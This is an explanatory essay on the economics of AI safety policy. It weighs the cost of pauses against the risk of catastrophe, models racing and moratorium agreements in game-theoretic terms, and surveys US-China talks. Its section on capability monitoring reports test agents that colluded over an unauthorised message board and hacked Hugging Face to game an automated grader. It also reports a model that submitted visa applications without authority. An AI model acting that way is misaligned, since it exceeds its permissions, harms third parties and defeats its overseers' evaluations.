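If the whole rise in growth came 3.5 to 5 months late, later income would be about half a percent lower at 3.5 percent growth, 2 to 3 percent lower at 10 percent growth and 7 to 10 percent lower at 30 percent growth. In return, safety researchers would have 3.5 to 5 extra months at the start, which would remove 26 to 35 percent of the later danger at the pace of research in Gan's scenario.

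A waiting period would probably achieve less than that, because most of the delay comes late, when models are improving fastest and are already dangerous. Gan tests a much stronger version, in which AI research always uses models that are 21 months old. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the effect ranges from a 36-point drop in the probability of catastrophe to a 12-point rise. If safety research is entirely useless, the probability rises by 16.8 points. A waiting period of two or three months would have a smaller effect in either direction. Pauses that move computing power into safety research early work more reliably, lowering the probability by 21 to 68 points across the same ten cases.

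Lifland considers 60 to 90 days a good first step but too short. He also prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safety lags behind their capabilities. Under a cap, as under any rule that fixes the use of computing power, regulators cannot be sure how much danger will remain. But they can at least count chips. Nobody can yet measure a monthly chance of catastrophe, although Gan assumes that somebody can.

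### How much to spend on safety

Society can also pay for safety with money instead of time, which is the subject of Charles Jones's 2025 working paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The value of life from his earlier work is enough for a rough answer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average American consumption. Spending 1 percent of consumption on safety for ten years costs about $4,000 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.04 percentage points ($4,000/$10 million).

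This calculation leaves out income growth, which one can add using the worked example from the discussion of cutoff risks. Growth makes the future more valuable and so more worth protecting. It also makes people richer, so giving up 1 percent of consumption hurts no more than before, and may hurt less. The table compares this spending with waiting a year before a launch that would carry a 4 percent risk today.

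| Yearly growth with AI | Risk reduction that justifies spending 1 percent of consumption for ten years | That justifies a one-year wait, logarithmic utility | That justifies a one-year wait, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 0.023 points | 0.13 points | Under 0.01 points |
| 10 percent | 0.017 points | 0.7 points | 0.12 points |
| 30 percent | 0.009 points | 1.3 points | 0.17 points |

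The spending column is almost the same for both kinds of utility. Even at low growth, a decade of large safety budgets is worth the money if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one part in 4,000. For scale, 1 percent of consumption is about $400 per American a year.

A low growth forecast has a larger effect on the choice between spending money and waiting. With 30 percent growth, a year's delay has to remove 19 to 150 times as much risk as the spending to be the better choice, so society should generally spend heavily before it waits. With 3.5 percent growth and a curvature of 2, a year's delay is a smaller sacrifice than the spending. Money and time also complement each other, because people learn little during a pause without funded researchers.

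Spending on safety research is still wasteful if there is little danger to remove or if the research doesn't work. At 3.5 percent growth, a ten-year programme that eliminated a quarter of the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk was above about 0.1 percent. At 30 percent growth, that threshold falls to about 0.035 percent. Someone who expects AI to be a modest product with almost no chance of causing a catastrophe can therefore consistently reject the programme. But to reject it on economic grounds while expecting modest growth and a 1 percent risk, they would have to argue that safety research removes less than about a fortieth of the danger.

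## Checking whether an agreement to slow down would hold

A country that would gain from slowing down may still refuse if it expects its rival to carry on. An agreement solves this problem only if neither side would do better by breaking it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to test this.

### Writing the choice as a game

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race or hold back for a year. Let 100 points stand for the value of a country's whole future, so that a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is an expected loss of 1 point. A's loss depends on:

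- d, the loss from a year's delay
- w, the value of being a year ahead, which the leading country gains and the other loses
- the risk of catastrophe, which is p0 if both hold back, p1 if one races and p2 if both race

| A's expected loss | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | p0 + d | p1 + d + w |
| A races | p1 − w | p2 |

B faces the same choice with the roles swapped. The next table is illustrative and uses invented risks of 2, 6 and 8 percent for p0, p1 and p2. The values of d (0.13, 0.7 and 1.3 points) come from the earlier comparison of waiting and spending. They are the reductions in risk that would justify a one-year wait under logarithmic utility. A one-year lead raises relative output by 1.5, 8 or 27 percent, and each percent counts as 0.2 points, another invented figure.

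| A's expected loss in points | 3.5 percent growth | 10 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| A races alone | 5.7 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| A holds back alone | 6.4 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| Both race | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With 30 percent growth, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does. It loses 0.6 points instead of 3.3 if B holds back, and 8 instead of 12.7 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and lose 8 points each, although they would have lost only 3.3 each if both had held back.

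With 3.5 percent growth, A does better by holding back no matter what B does, so the two countries hardly need an agreement. At 10 percent, each country wants to do what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on trust.

Three comparisons show which game the countries are in:

- A races against a rival that holds back if w + d is greater than p1 − p0 (4 points in the example).
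- A races against a rival that races if w + d is greater than p2 − p1 (2 points).
- Both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing if d is less than p2 − p0 (6 points).

The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when all three conditions hold. In the example, that happens once growth passes about 17 percent a year. Below about 9 percent, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races. Most of the temptation comes from the value of being first, which makes up 5.4 of the 6.7 points at 30 percent growth. A government that did not mind losing a year's income growth would therefore still want to race.

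For simplicity, the example keeps the danger the same at every growth rate, which is probably wrong. If AI that brought explosive growth were two and a half times as dangerous, the risks would be 5, 15 and 20 percent. The temptation of 6.7 points would then be too small to make A break a mutual pause, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a question of trust. If AI that brought 3.5 percent growth carried only a tenth of the original danger, the temptation of 0.43 points would slightly exceed the 0.4 points of added risk. That would again be a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement would save each country less than half a point. Whether countries race therefore depends on how large the temptation is compared with the added risk, not on the growth rate alone.

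Countries that face the same dilemma repeatedly have another reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that this requires players to be patient and able to detect and punish cheating well enough. An AI race might not offer many rounds, since a country that expects one victory to settle everything has little reason to fear later punishment. Dasdan rates AI as less favourable to cooperation than past arms control on most of eight dimensions, though these ratings are qualitative. Having more players also usually makes cooperation harder, because each bears a smaller share of the harm it causes.

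### "Racing to the Precipice"

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, "Racing to the Precipice", in 2016. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and extra safety slows the team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival whose AI is safe. Such a loss is as good as winning when e is 0 and as bad as a catastrophe when e is 1.

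When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, measured as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Winning this way gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − e), where e is how bad losing is relative to a catastrophe. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can be no safer than Δ/e. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 − Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, that risk is 80 percent if losing is as bad as a catastrophe, 60 percent if it is half as bad, and zero if it is a fifth as bad.

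Faster economic growth raises enmity, meaning the harm a country suffers if its rival wins the AI race. At 3.5 percent growth, a country that finishes a year behind loses little output, so the leader can be careful unless the loser also fears for its security. At 30 percent growth, the same delay does more harm and reduces safety.

In this model, the danger also rises when there are more teams and when teams have better information about how close their rivals are. The second result complicates arms control, because the inspections that make a pause trustworthy would also show each side how close the race would be if the agreement collapsed. Two assumptions limit the model. At the highest level of enmity, a catastrophe is no worse than losing to a rival, and no team can decide to stop.

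### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models an AI race in which a catastrophe can be much worse than even total defeat by the rival. Two states choose between racing, which gives the winner a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and pausing, which removes the danger but makes victory less likely. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe does harm C to each state. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).

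Suppose two equally capable states compete for everything, with fairly little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance to 82 percent, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), where C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. Racing is then worth less than 0.5 if C is above 1.6, so a mutual pause is stable as long as each state believes C is above that level. If the rival races, a state that pauses has an 18 percent chance of winning, and pausing is the better choice only if C is above 8.9.

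The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for two equal rivals:

| Winner's advantage W | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row fits the low-growth picture, in which the winner's advantage is small. Neither state then has a reason to race.

Under explosive growth, whether a mutual pause is stable depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose the winner becomes 55 times richer while the loser lives as well as today. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier for cutoff risks, winning raises utility from 6 to 10 and a catastrophe lowers it from 6 to 0, so C is 6/4, or 1.5, which is just too low for a stable pause. At curvature 2, where extra income loses its value faster, winning adds only about 1, so C is about 6 and the pause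 is stable.

A clear lead creates a different problem, because the leader can choose to pause while the follower races. This happens when W is 1, C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader is confident enough to be careful, but the follower sees racing as its only chance to get ahead. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier, because the reward for racing is less certain.

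A "pause" in this model means careful development. A state that pauses can still win and receive the full prize, so the model includes no loss from delay. It would need to include one to be much use for studying a real halt, especially with explosive growth. Roussel and colleagues also set the 15 percent risk by judgment, based on surveys of researchers, and they keep it the same whatever AI does for the economy.

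Their claim that a moratorium is becoming more plausible rests on signs that people take the danger more seriously, including polls, open letters, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Public concern may well be growing, but it does not show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to its rival.

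### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

In a real agreement, each side also has time to notice cheating and respond, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much. It uses the same AI development scenario as Gan's work on safety rules, but adds a rival country that starts six months behind.

If the leader stops completely, its rival needs more than six months to catch up, because the rival gets about 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Gan estimates 12 months, a figure chosen to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The leading country could therefore pause alone for about a year without losing its lead. In the scenario, this lowers the risk of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent if both countries pause for a year.

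An agreement matters more for longer pauses. If both countries stop for two years, the risk falls to 7 percent. But this assumes that all danger ends when the first country completes the transition to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country has finished too, the agreement achieves almost nothing, and the risk after a two-year pause is 79 percent.

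To see whether the countries would comply, Gan gives each outcome a value:

| A's payoff | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| A advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, an agreement to slow down is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival cheating in time can restart its own programme, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If q is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q. Complying yields 2.5, so the incentive to cheat disappears once q exceeds about 32 percent, a fairly modest chance of detection.

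Inspectors have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The rival needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. Inspectors must therefore search harder over time to have the same chance of catching a cheater in time, which makes monitoring more expensive. Monitoring eventually costs more than either country gains from the agreement, after 18.9 months in the main example.

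| Change to the main example | Last month in which both sides would comply |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The rival has equal computing power but is still six months behind | Never |

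These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and Gan says no evidence could guide the choice. How the results rank is more useful than the exact dates. Cheap monitoring matters a great deal, and agreements are harder between near equals than between a clear leader and a follower. If the gap between the United States and China is closing, an agreement between them is getting harder.

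A growing supply of chips lets companies recover quickly after a pause, but it also makes the pause harder to keep. Governments could freeze the supply of computing power to stop the catch-up time from shrinking, but then companies would no longer recover quickly, and customers would lose any services the extra chips could have run.

The example also sets a low standard for success. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would escape detection 68 percent of the time, and a government that feared for its survival would want better odds. Gan counts only the money spent on inspections, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. On the other hand, the example treats any overtaking during the pause as decisive, even though the original leader would still finish first after restarting.

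An agreement can even fail because governments think a race would be too dangerous. The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If governments believed the scenario's figure of 80 percent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, and the rival would know that any threat to restart was empty. Cooperation would become possible only after 6.1 months of safety research had made the threat believable, and it would last until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is only 28 percent, the gains from the agreement barely outweigh the burden of monitoring, even at the start.

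### How growth pulls in both directions

Faster growth makes controlling AI more valuable. That raises the reward for cheating, but it also gives both countries more to protect and more to share. Gan's formulas show how these effects combine. In the main example, control of AI is worth four times as much as survival without it, and a country has an even chance of gaining control in an open race. Putting other values into the same formulas, with everything else unchanged, gives these approximate results:

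| Value of control (survival = 1) | Each side's gain from a mutual pause, before monitoring costs | Chance of detection needed | Last month in which both sides would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 | 21 percent | 30 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 32 percent | 19 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 50 percent | 11 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 62 percent | 20 |
| 30 | 5.4 | 64 percent | 27 |

A larger prize at first shortens the agreement because cheating becomes more tempting. Once the prize's value passes about 8, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises only slowly, while the gain from avoiding a dangerous race keeps growing and can justify more inspections. A long agreement is therefore possible even when the prize is very large. If control is worth no more than twice as much as survival, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause, so they need no monitoring.

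This hopeful result for large prizes depends on inspections costing the same in a booming economy. An economy that grew by 30 percent a year would probably build chips faster. In the main example, doubling computing power every three months instead of six shortens the agreement by eight months. Secrets would also be worth more, so governments might resist inspections that they would otherwise accept.

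A larger surplus can also help keep the follower in the agreement, because the countries can divide it. If the leader's chance of gaining control in a race is 55 percent instead of 50, the follower expects less from a mutual pause and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement holds only until month 10.8. The leader could offset this by promising the follower a larger share of AI's benefits. Explosive growth leaves plenty to share, but a follower that expects the leader to dominate the world might not believe the promise.

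Governments that expect little growth from AI are less tempted to cheat on an agreement to slow down, but they also have less urgent reasons to make one. A government that expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth may see little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It might still accept them if it feared cyberattacks or losing control of AI, since those dangers do not require fast growth. But it might find them harder to imagine without an economic boom.

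### Proposals for slowing down

The main proposals differ in who would agree, what they would limit and how anyone could check compliance. Two would bind governments: the AI Futures Project's international plan, called Plan A, and a treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has proposed shared limits for AI companies. The United States and China have so far agreed on something much smaller, a channel for talking about AI incidents.

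| Proposal | Parties | What it would limit | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | United States and China first, then other major powers | Advances beyond the level of top human experts, from 2035 to 2040 | Chip counts, audited data centres, transparent research |
| Draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | The scale of AI training, and dangerous research | Verification designed for parties that distrust each other |
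| OpenAI's limits | Leading AI companies | How far AI may exceed human abilities | A shared measure of capability |
| Incident channel | United States and China | Nothing | None |

Under Plan A, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026). The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example could last, so it would need much cheaper inspections or slower growth in computing power, and probably both.

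Plan A's pause would begin late, when AI already matched the best human experts. Businesses could presumably go on using that AI, so much of the economic benefit might arrive despite the pause, even with explosive growth. The draft treaty would stop dangerous advances much earlier, until developers could proceed safely, while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. In the low-growth picture, people would lose little under the treaty, because those applications might provide much of AI's benefit. If explosive growth requires more capable AI, the treaty would delay most of that growth, and each country would have a stronger reason to cheat.

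Both plans rely on verification. Large data centres need a lot of chips and electricity, which makes them easier to find than secret software. Research is harder to monitor, since a person can memorise a better training method.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that wants what people want, if it were far beyond their understanding.

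Companies can follow a shared limit only if they can measure it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model scores lower.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could then build a far more capable model without appearing to break the limit.

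This objection is serious, because a company that cheats while staying within the official measure would not be caught. The limits would also have to cover rivals that have not joined. American companies that slowed down together could still lose their lead to Chinese ones, and each additional competitor makes restraint harder to sustain. A shared measure could still help companies that already want to slow down but do not trust each other, as in the 10 percent column of the worked example.

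### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Amodei and Altman called for slower AI progress in September 2026, few observers expected the American and Chinese governments to agree to it. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both leaders seemed uninterested and perhaps hostile. The Atlantic Council's commentary *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also expressed doubt, but did not rule out diplomatic progress, because fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their meeting.

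US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling such incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits for November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though some experts thought regular contact could stop problems from escalating.

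A hotline is useful for preventing mistakes. If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Regular communication could also help with trust when both sides prefer restraint but fear being the only one to hold back. But a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down or let the other look inside its data centres, so it doesn't change the payoffs in any of the games above.

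At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment limits how fast AI improves. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

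China might not welcome an American plan for a slowdown, despite Xi's position. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, several Chinese experts argue that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, in effect describes a prisoner's dilemma, saying that no company will really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Another Global Times article, Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, argues for cooperation on the grounds that even a "winner" could not escape AI's dangers.

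The suspicion that American safety concerns are a pretext has some basis, although a state newspaper has reasons to promote it. When Amodei called for pacing, he also asked for tighter chip export controls and action against Chinese companies that train models on American ones. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen summit, and that the dispute over them remains unresolved.

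Such measures can both help and weaken an agreement. In Gan's model, if the follower learns from the leader at half the rate, it takes 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12, so the leader has more time to respond to cheating. But if the measures also improve the leader's chances in an open race, the follower has less to gain from a pause. If Washington offered to relax some controls in return for inspections, it would lose part of that extra time but give Beijing a stronger reason to comply.

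## Testing safety arguments under both growth pictures

Governments have to choose safety measures before anyone knows how much faster AI will make economies grow. Some arguments for those measures hold at any growth rate, while others fail if the forecast changes. The growth-swap test identifies which arguments depend on the forecast. A reader works out an argument's conclusion at 3.5 percent growth, then again at 30 percent with every other premise unchanged, and compares the two. The conclusion may stay the same, become stronger or weaker, or reverse, so that a measure worth taking at one rate is not worth taking at the other.

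Changing only the growth rate shows how much an argument depends on it. But AI that brought explosive growth would probably also be more dangerous, so it helps to repeat the test with both growth and danger increased.

### Companies do not pay for all the harm they cause

A company that doesn't have to pay for all the damage it causes will spend too little on preventing it. Suppose the expected damage from an AI release is $1 billion, and courts would make the company pay $200 million of that. The company has a financial reason to spend up to $200 million on prevention, although society would gain from spending up to $1 billion. Neither figure depends on a growth rate, so the company would still spend too little under either growth picture.

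Writers with very different expectations of AI make this argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to harms that people already suffer, such as fake intimate images. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies it to an economy full of autonomous agents that nobody has properly checked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because competition discourages precaution.

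The argument gets stronger as the possible harm grows. If a life is valued at $10 million, an accident that killed a million Americans would cause a $10 trillion loss. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of that, however strict the law. Explosive growth might make the company ten times as valuable, but it would probably make larger accidents possible too. After an accident that killed everyone, nobody could sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the competitors in an AI race would suffer such a catastrophe themselves. That gives them some reason to be careful, but an executive who feared only for their own life would still be ignoring the risk to eight billion other people.

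This is a case for more spending on safety, but not necessarily for slower progress. AI companies don't receive all the benefits of their products either, and with 30 percent growth the benefits that go to others could be enormous. A company that considered only its profits might then develop AI too slowly. The case for safety spending also has exceptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that counting harm to consumers does not always raise the best level of investment in safety, because safer products lead firms to produce more, and the extra output can cause more accidents in total.

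### Danger follows capability, not GDP

If danger depends on what AI can do, governments should monitor AI's abilities rather than wait for growth figures. A serious incident in July 2026 supports this. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the break-in at Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research.

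Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated grader would score them, so that they could trick it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical.

Economic growth was fairly ordinary at the time, so anyone relying on GDP or output per hour for a warning would have seen little sign of trouble. The figures for the quarter also came out only in the autumn.

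The incident does not show that AI is about to cause a catastrophe. The damage was minimal, the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards against hacking for the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it arose in training. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, but presents this as a personal view. The incident is also no evidence about future growth, since capable agents could misbehave during a test under either growth picture.

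*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments base safety and security measures on what AI can do, and help for workers on observed changes in jobs and productivity. One of its suggested triggers for rethinking policy is AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

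This advice holds at every growth rate, because GDP might never show a warning sign if growth is low, and would show one if growth is explosive, but perhaps too late. Growth still matters somewhat to danger, since a faulty system can do more damage once businesses and governments depend on it, and fast growth probably requires them to depend heavily on AI.

### Irreversible steps deserve caution

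Suppose an irreversible step has a 10 percent chance of halving everyone's later income, and a year of study would find and fix the fault. Going ahead now has an expected loss of 5 percent of later income. Waiting a year loses 1.4 percent at 3.5 percent growth, 7 percent at 10 percent growth and 22 percent at 30 percent growth. Waiting is therefore better only if growth is below about 7.4 percent a year.

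If the 10 percent chance is of killing everyone, waiting is better at all three rates. When a year of life is valued at six years' consumption, a 10 percent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 60 percent of consumption. The case for caution therefore depends on the forecast when the risk is lesser permanent damage, but not when the risk is extinction.

Both examples assume that a year's study would reveal the fault. If people can discover a harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing about it by waiting, whatever the growth rate.

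*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) considers what to do when nobody can give probabilities. It recommends choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome, which in its model leads to higher taxes and stricter caps. The rule requires no growth forecast, but its result depends on which outcomes people consider. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing could count billions of avoidable deaths as the worst outcome of waiting, and the rule would no longer clearly favour caution.

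### The price of a pause and the price of a lead

The claim that a pause costs little is defensible only if AI raises growth modestly. A one-year delay in faster growth would cost an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, about $600 a year at 3.5 percent growth, $2,900 at 10 percent and $8,600 at 30 percent.

A better version of the claim is that a pause removes enough danger to justify the loss. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, a one-year pause had to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.13 percentage points at 3.5 percent growth and by ten times as much, 1.3 points, at 30 percent growth. If explosive growth also made AI ten times as dangerous, a pause that removed the same share of the danger would be about as easy to justify as at 3.5 percent growth.

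The claim that a country must keep its lead whatever the consequences fails under both growth pictures. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan treats AI as a race for global dominance that the country should win, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). That view does not by itself imply that every risk is acceptable, but some supporters of racing argue as if it did.

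To set an upper limit on the economic loss from falling a year behind, suppose it equals the loss from a year's delay. This assumption favors the case for racing, because a rival's success mostly changes relative income and could even make other countries richer. With logarithmic utility and the same value of life, avoiding the loss would justify about 0.2 percentage points of extra catastrophic risk at 3.5 percent growth, 1.3 points at 10 percent and 4 points at 30 percent. Fear of domination can justify much more risk, but only up to the earlier cutoffs of 22 to 25 percent.

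The weaker claim that a lead in AI has some value holds under both growth pictures, and it gets stronger as expected growth rises. At 3.5 percent growth, the claim is a strong argument only if there is a specific military reason to want the lead.

### Applying the test to safety measures

The percentages for delay in the table assume that the whole rise in growth comes late, with no catching up afterwards.

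| Measure | Benefit, low growth | Cost, low growth | Benefit, explosive growth | Cost, explosive growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and testing | Finds security flaws and unsafe behaviour | 0.1 percent of later income for a month's review | Finds more dangerous faults | 2 percent of later income | Keeps its sign if tests work |
| Incident reporting | Others can fix the same fault | Staff time | Earlier warning of worse accidents | Staff time and some secrecy | Keeps its sign and gets stronger |
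| Funding for safety research | More reliable products and some risk removed | $400 per American a year for a large programme | More risk removed | The same sum, but easier to afford | Keeps its sign and gets stronger |
| Cyber and biological defences | Protection from today's hackers and from epidemics | Public money | Some protection from much stronger attackers | More public money, but easier to afford | Keeps its sign and gets stronger |
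| Export controls | Helps protect a lead worth about 1 percent of relative output | Lost sales and worse relations | Helps protect a lead worth 13 to 20 percent | A rival has more reason to attack | Depends on growth and military value |
| One-year pause | Time for safety research | 1.4 percent of later income | More valuable time for research | 22 percent of later income | Depends on the danger removed |
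| Indefinite halt | Avoids the danger from new models | Up to 14 percent of income after ten years | Avoids a larger danger | Up to 91 percent of income after ten years | Can reverse |

According to Newsday (2026), a June 2026 executive order lets the US government vet the security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Each model would reach the public a month late, but the delays would not accumulate because developers could work on the next model during the review. Even if the rise in growth also came a month late, later income would be only 0.1 percent lower at 3.5 percent growth, 0.6 percent lower at 10 percent and 2 percent lower at 30 percent, where the loss is large enough to make a useless review a real waste.

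Outsiders cannot easily judge how useful the government's tests are because the process is confidential. In a September letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the administration to publish the framework.

**Incident reporting.** Incident reports let other developers look for the same fault in their own systems. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident led the White House task force on AI to take its first action. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force told companies that disclosing and fixing such incidents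 was mandatory, but its statement named no penalties.

The delay of about five months between the first application and the report would matter more if AI improved very quickly, because developers might have replaced the model several times by then. Explosive growth therefore strengthens the case for short reporting deadlines. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that, despite legal duties to report, similar incidents could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose.

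**Funding for safety research.** The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists research priorities, including verifying that systems work as specified, monitoring and controlling them, and making society more resilient. A business that buys AI software would benefit from much of this work even if growth never rose above 3.5 percent. By the earlier estimate, spending 1 percent of consumption for ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by a few hundredths of a percentage point, and at high growth an even smaller reduction is enough. The spending would still not be worthwhile if the research achieved nothing or there were almost no risk to reduce.

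**Cyber and biological defences.** Suppose the United States spends $10 billion a year for ten years, about $30 per American each year, on protection against epidemics. An epidemic that killed a million Americans would cause a $10 trillion loss, so the programme is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by one percentage point. This calculation doesn't depend on a growth rate, or on whether the germ comes from nature or from someone using AI. Better security software likewise protects people from criminals who already exist. More capable attackers would make both kinds of defence more valuable, but could also overwhelm them.

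At 3.5 percent growth, the present American lead of six to nine months is worth so little in relative output that lost chip sales could easily outweigh the economic gain from protecting it with export controls. The case for controls then has to be military. At 30 percent growth, controls would protect a much more valuable lead, but they could also be more dangerous, because a rival that expects to fall far behind has more reason to attack and may be less willing to accept inspections.

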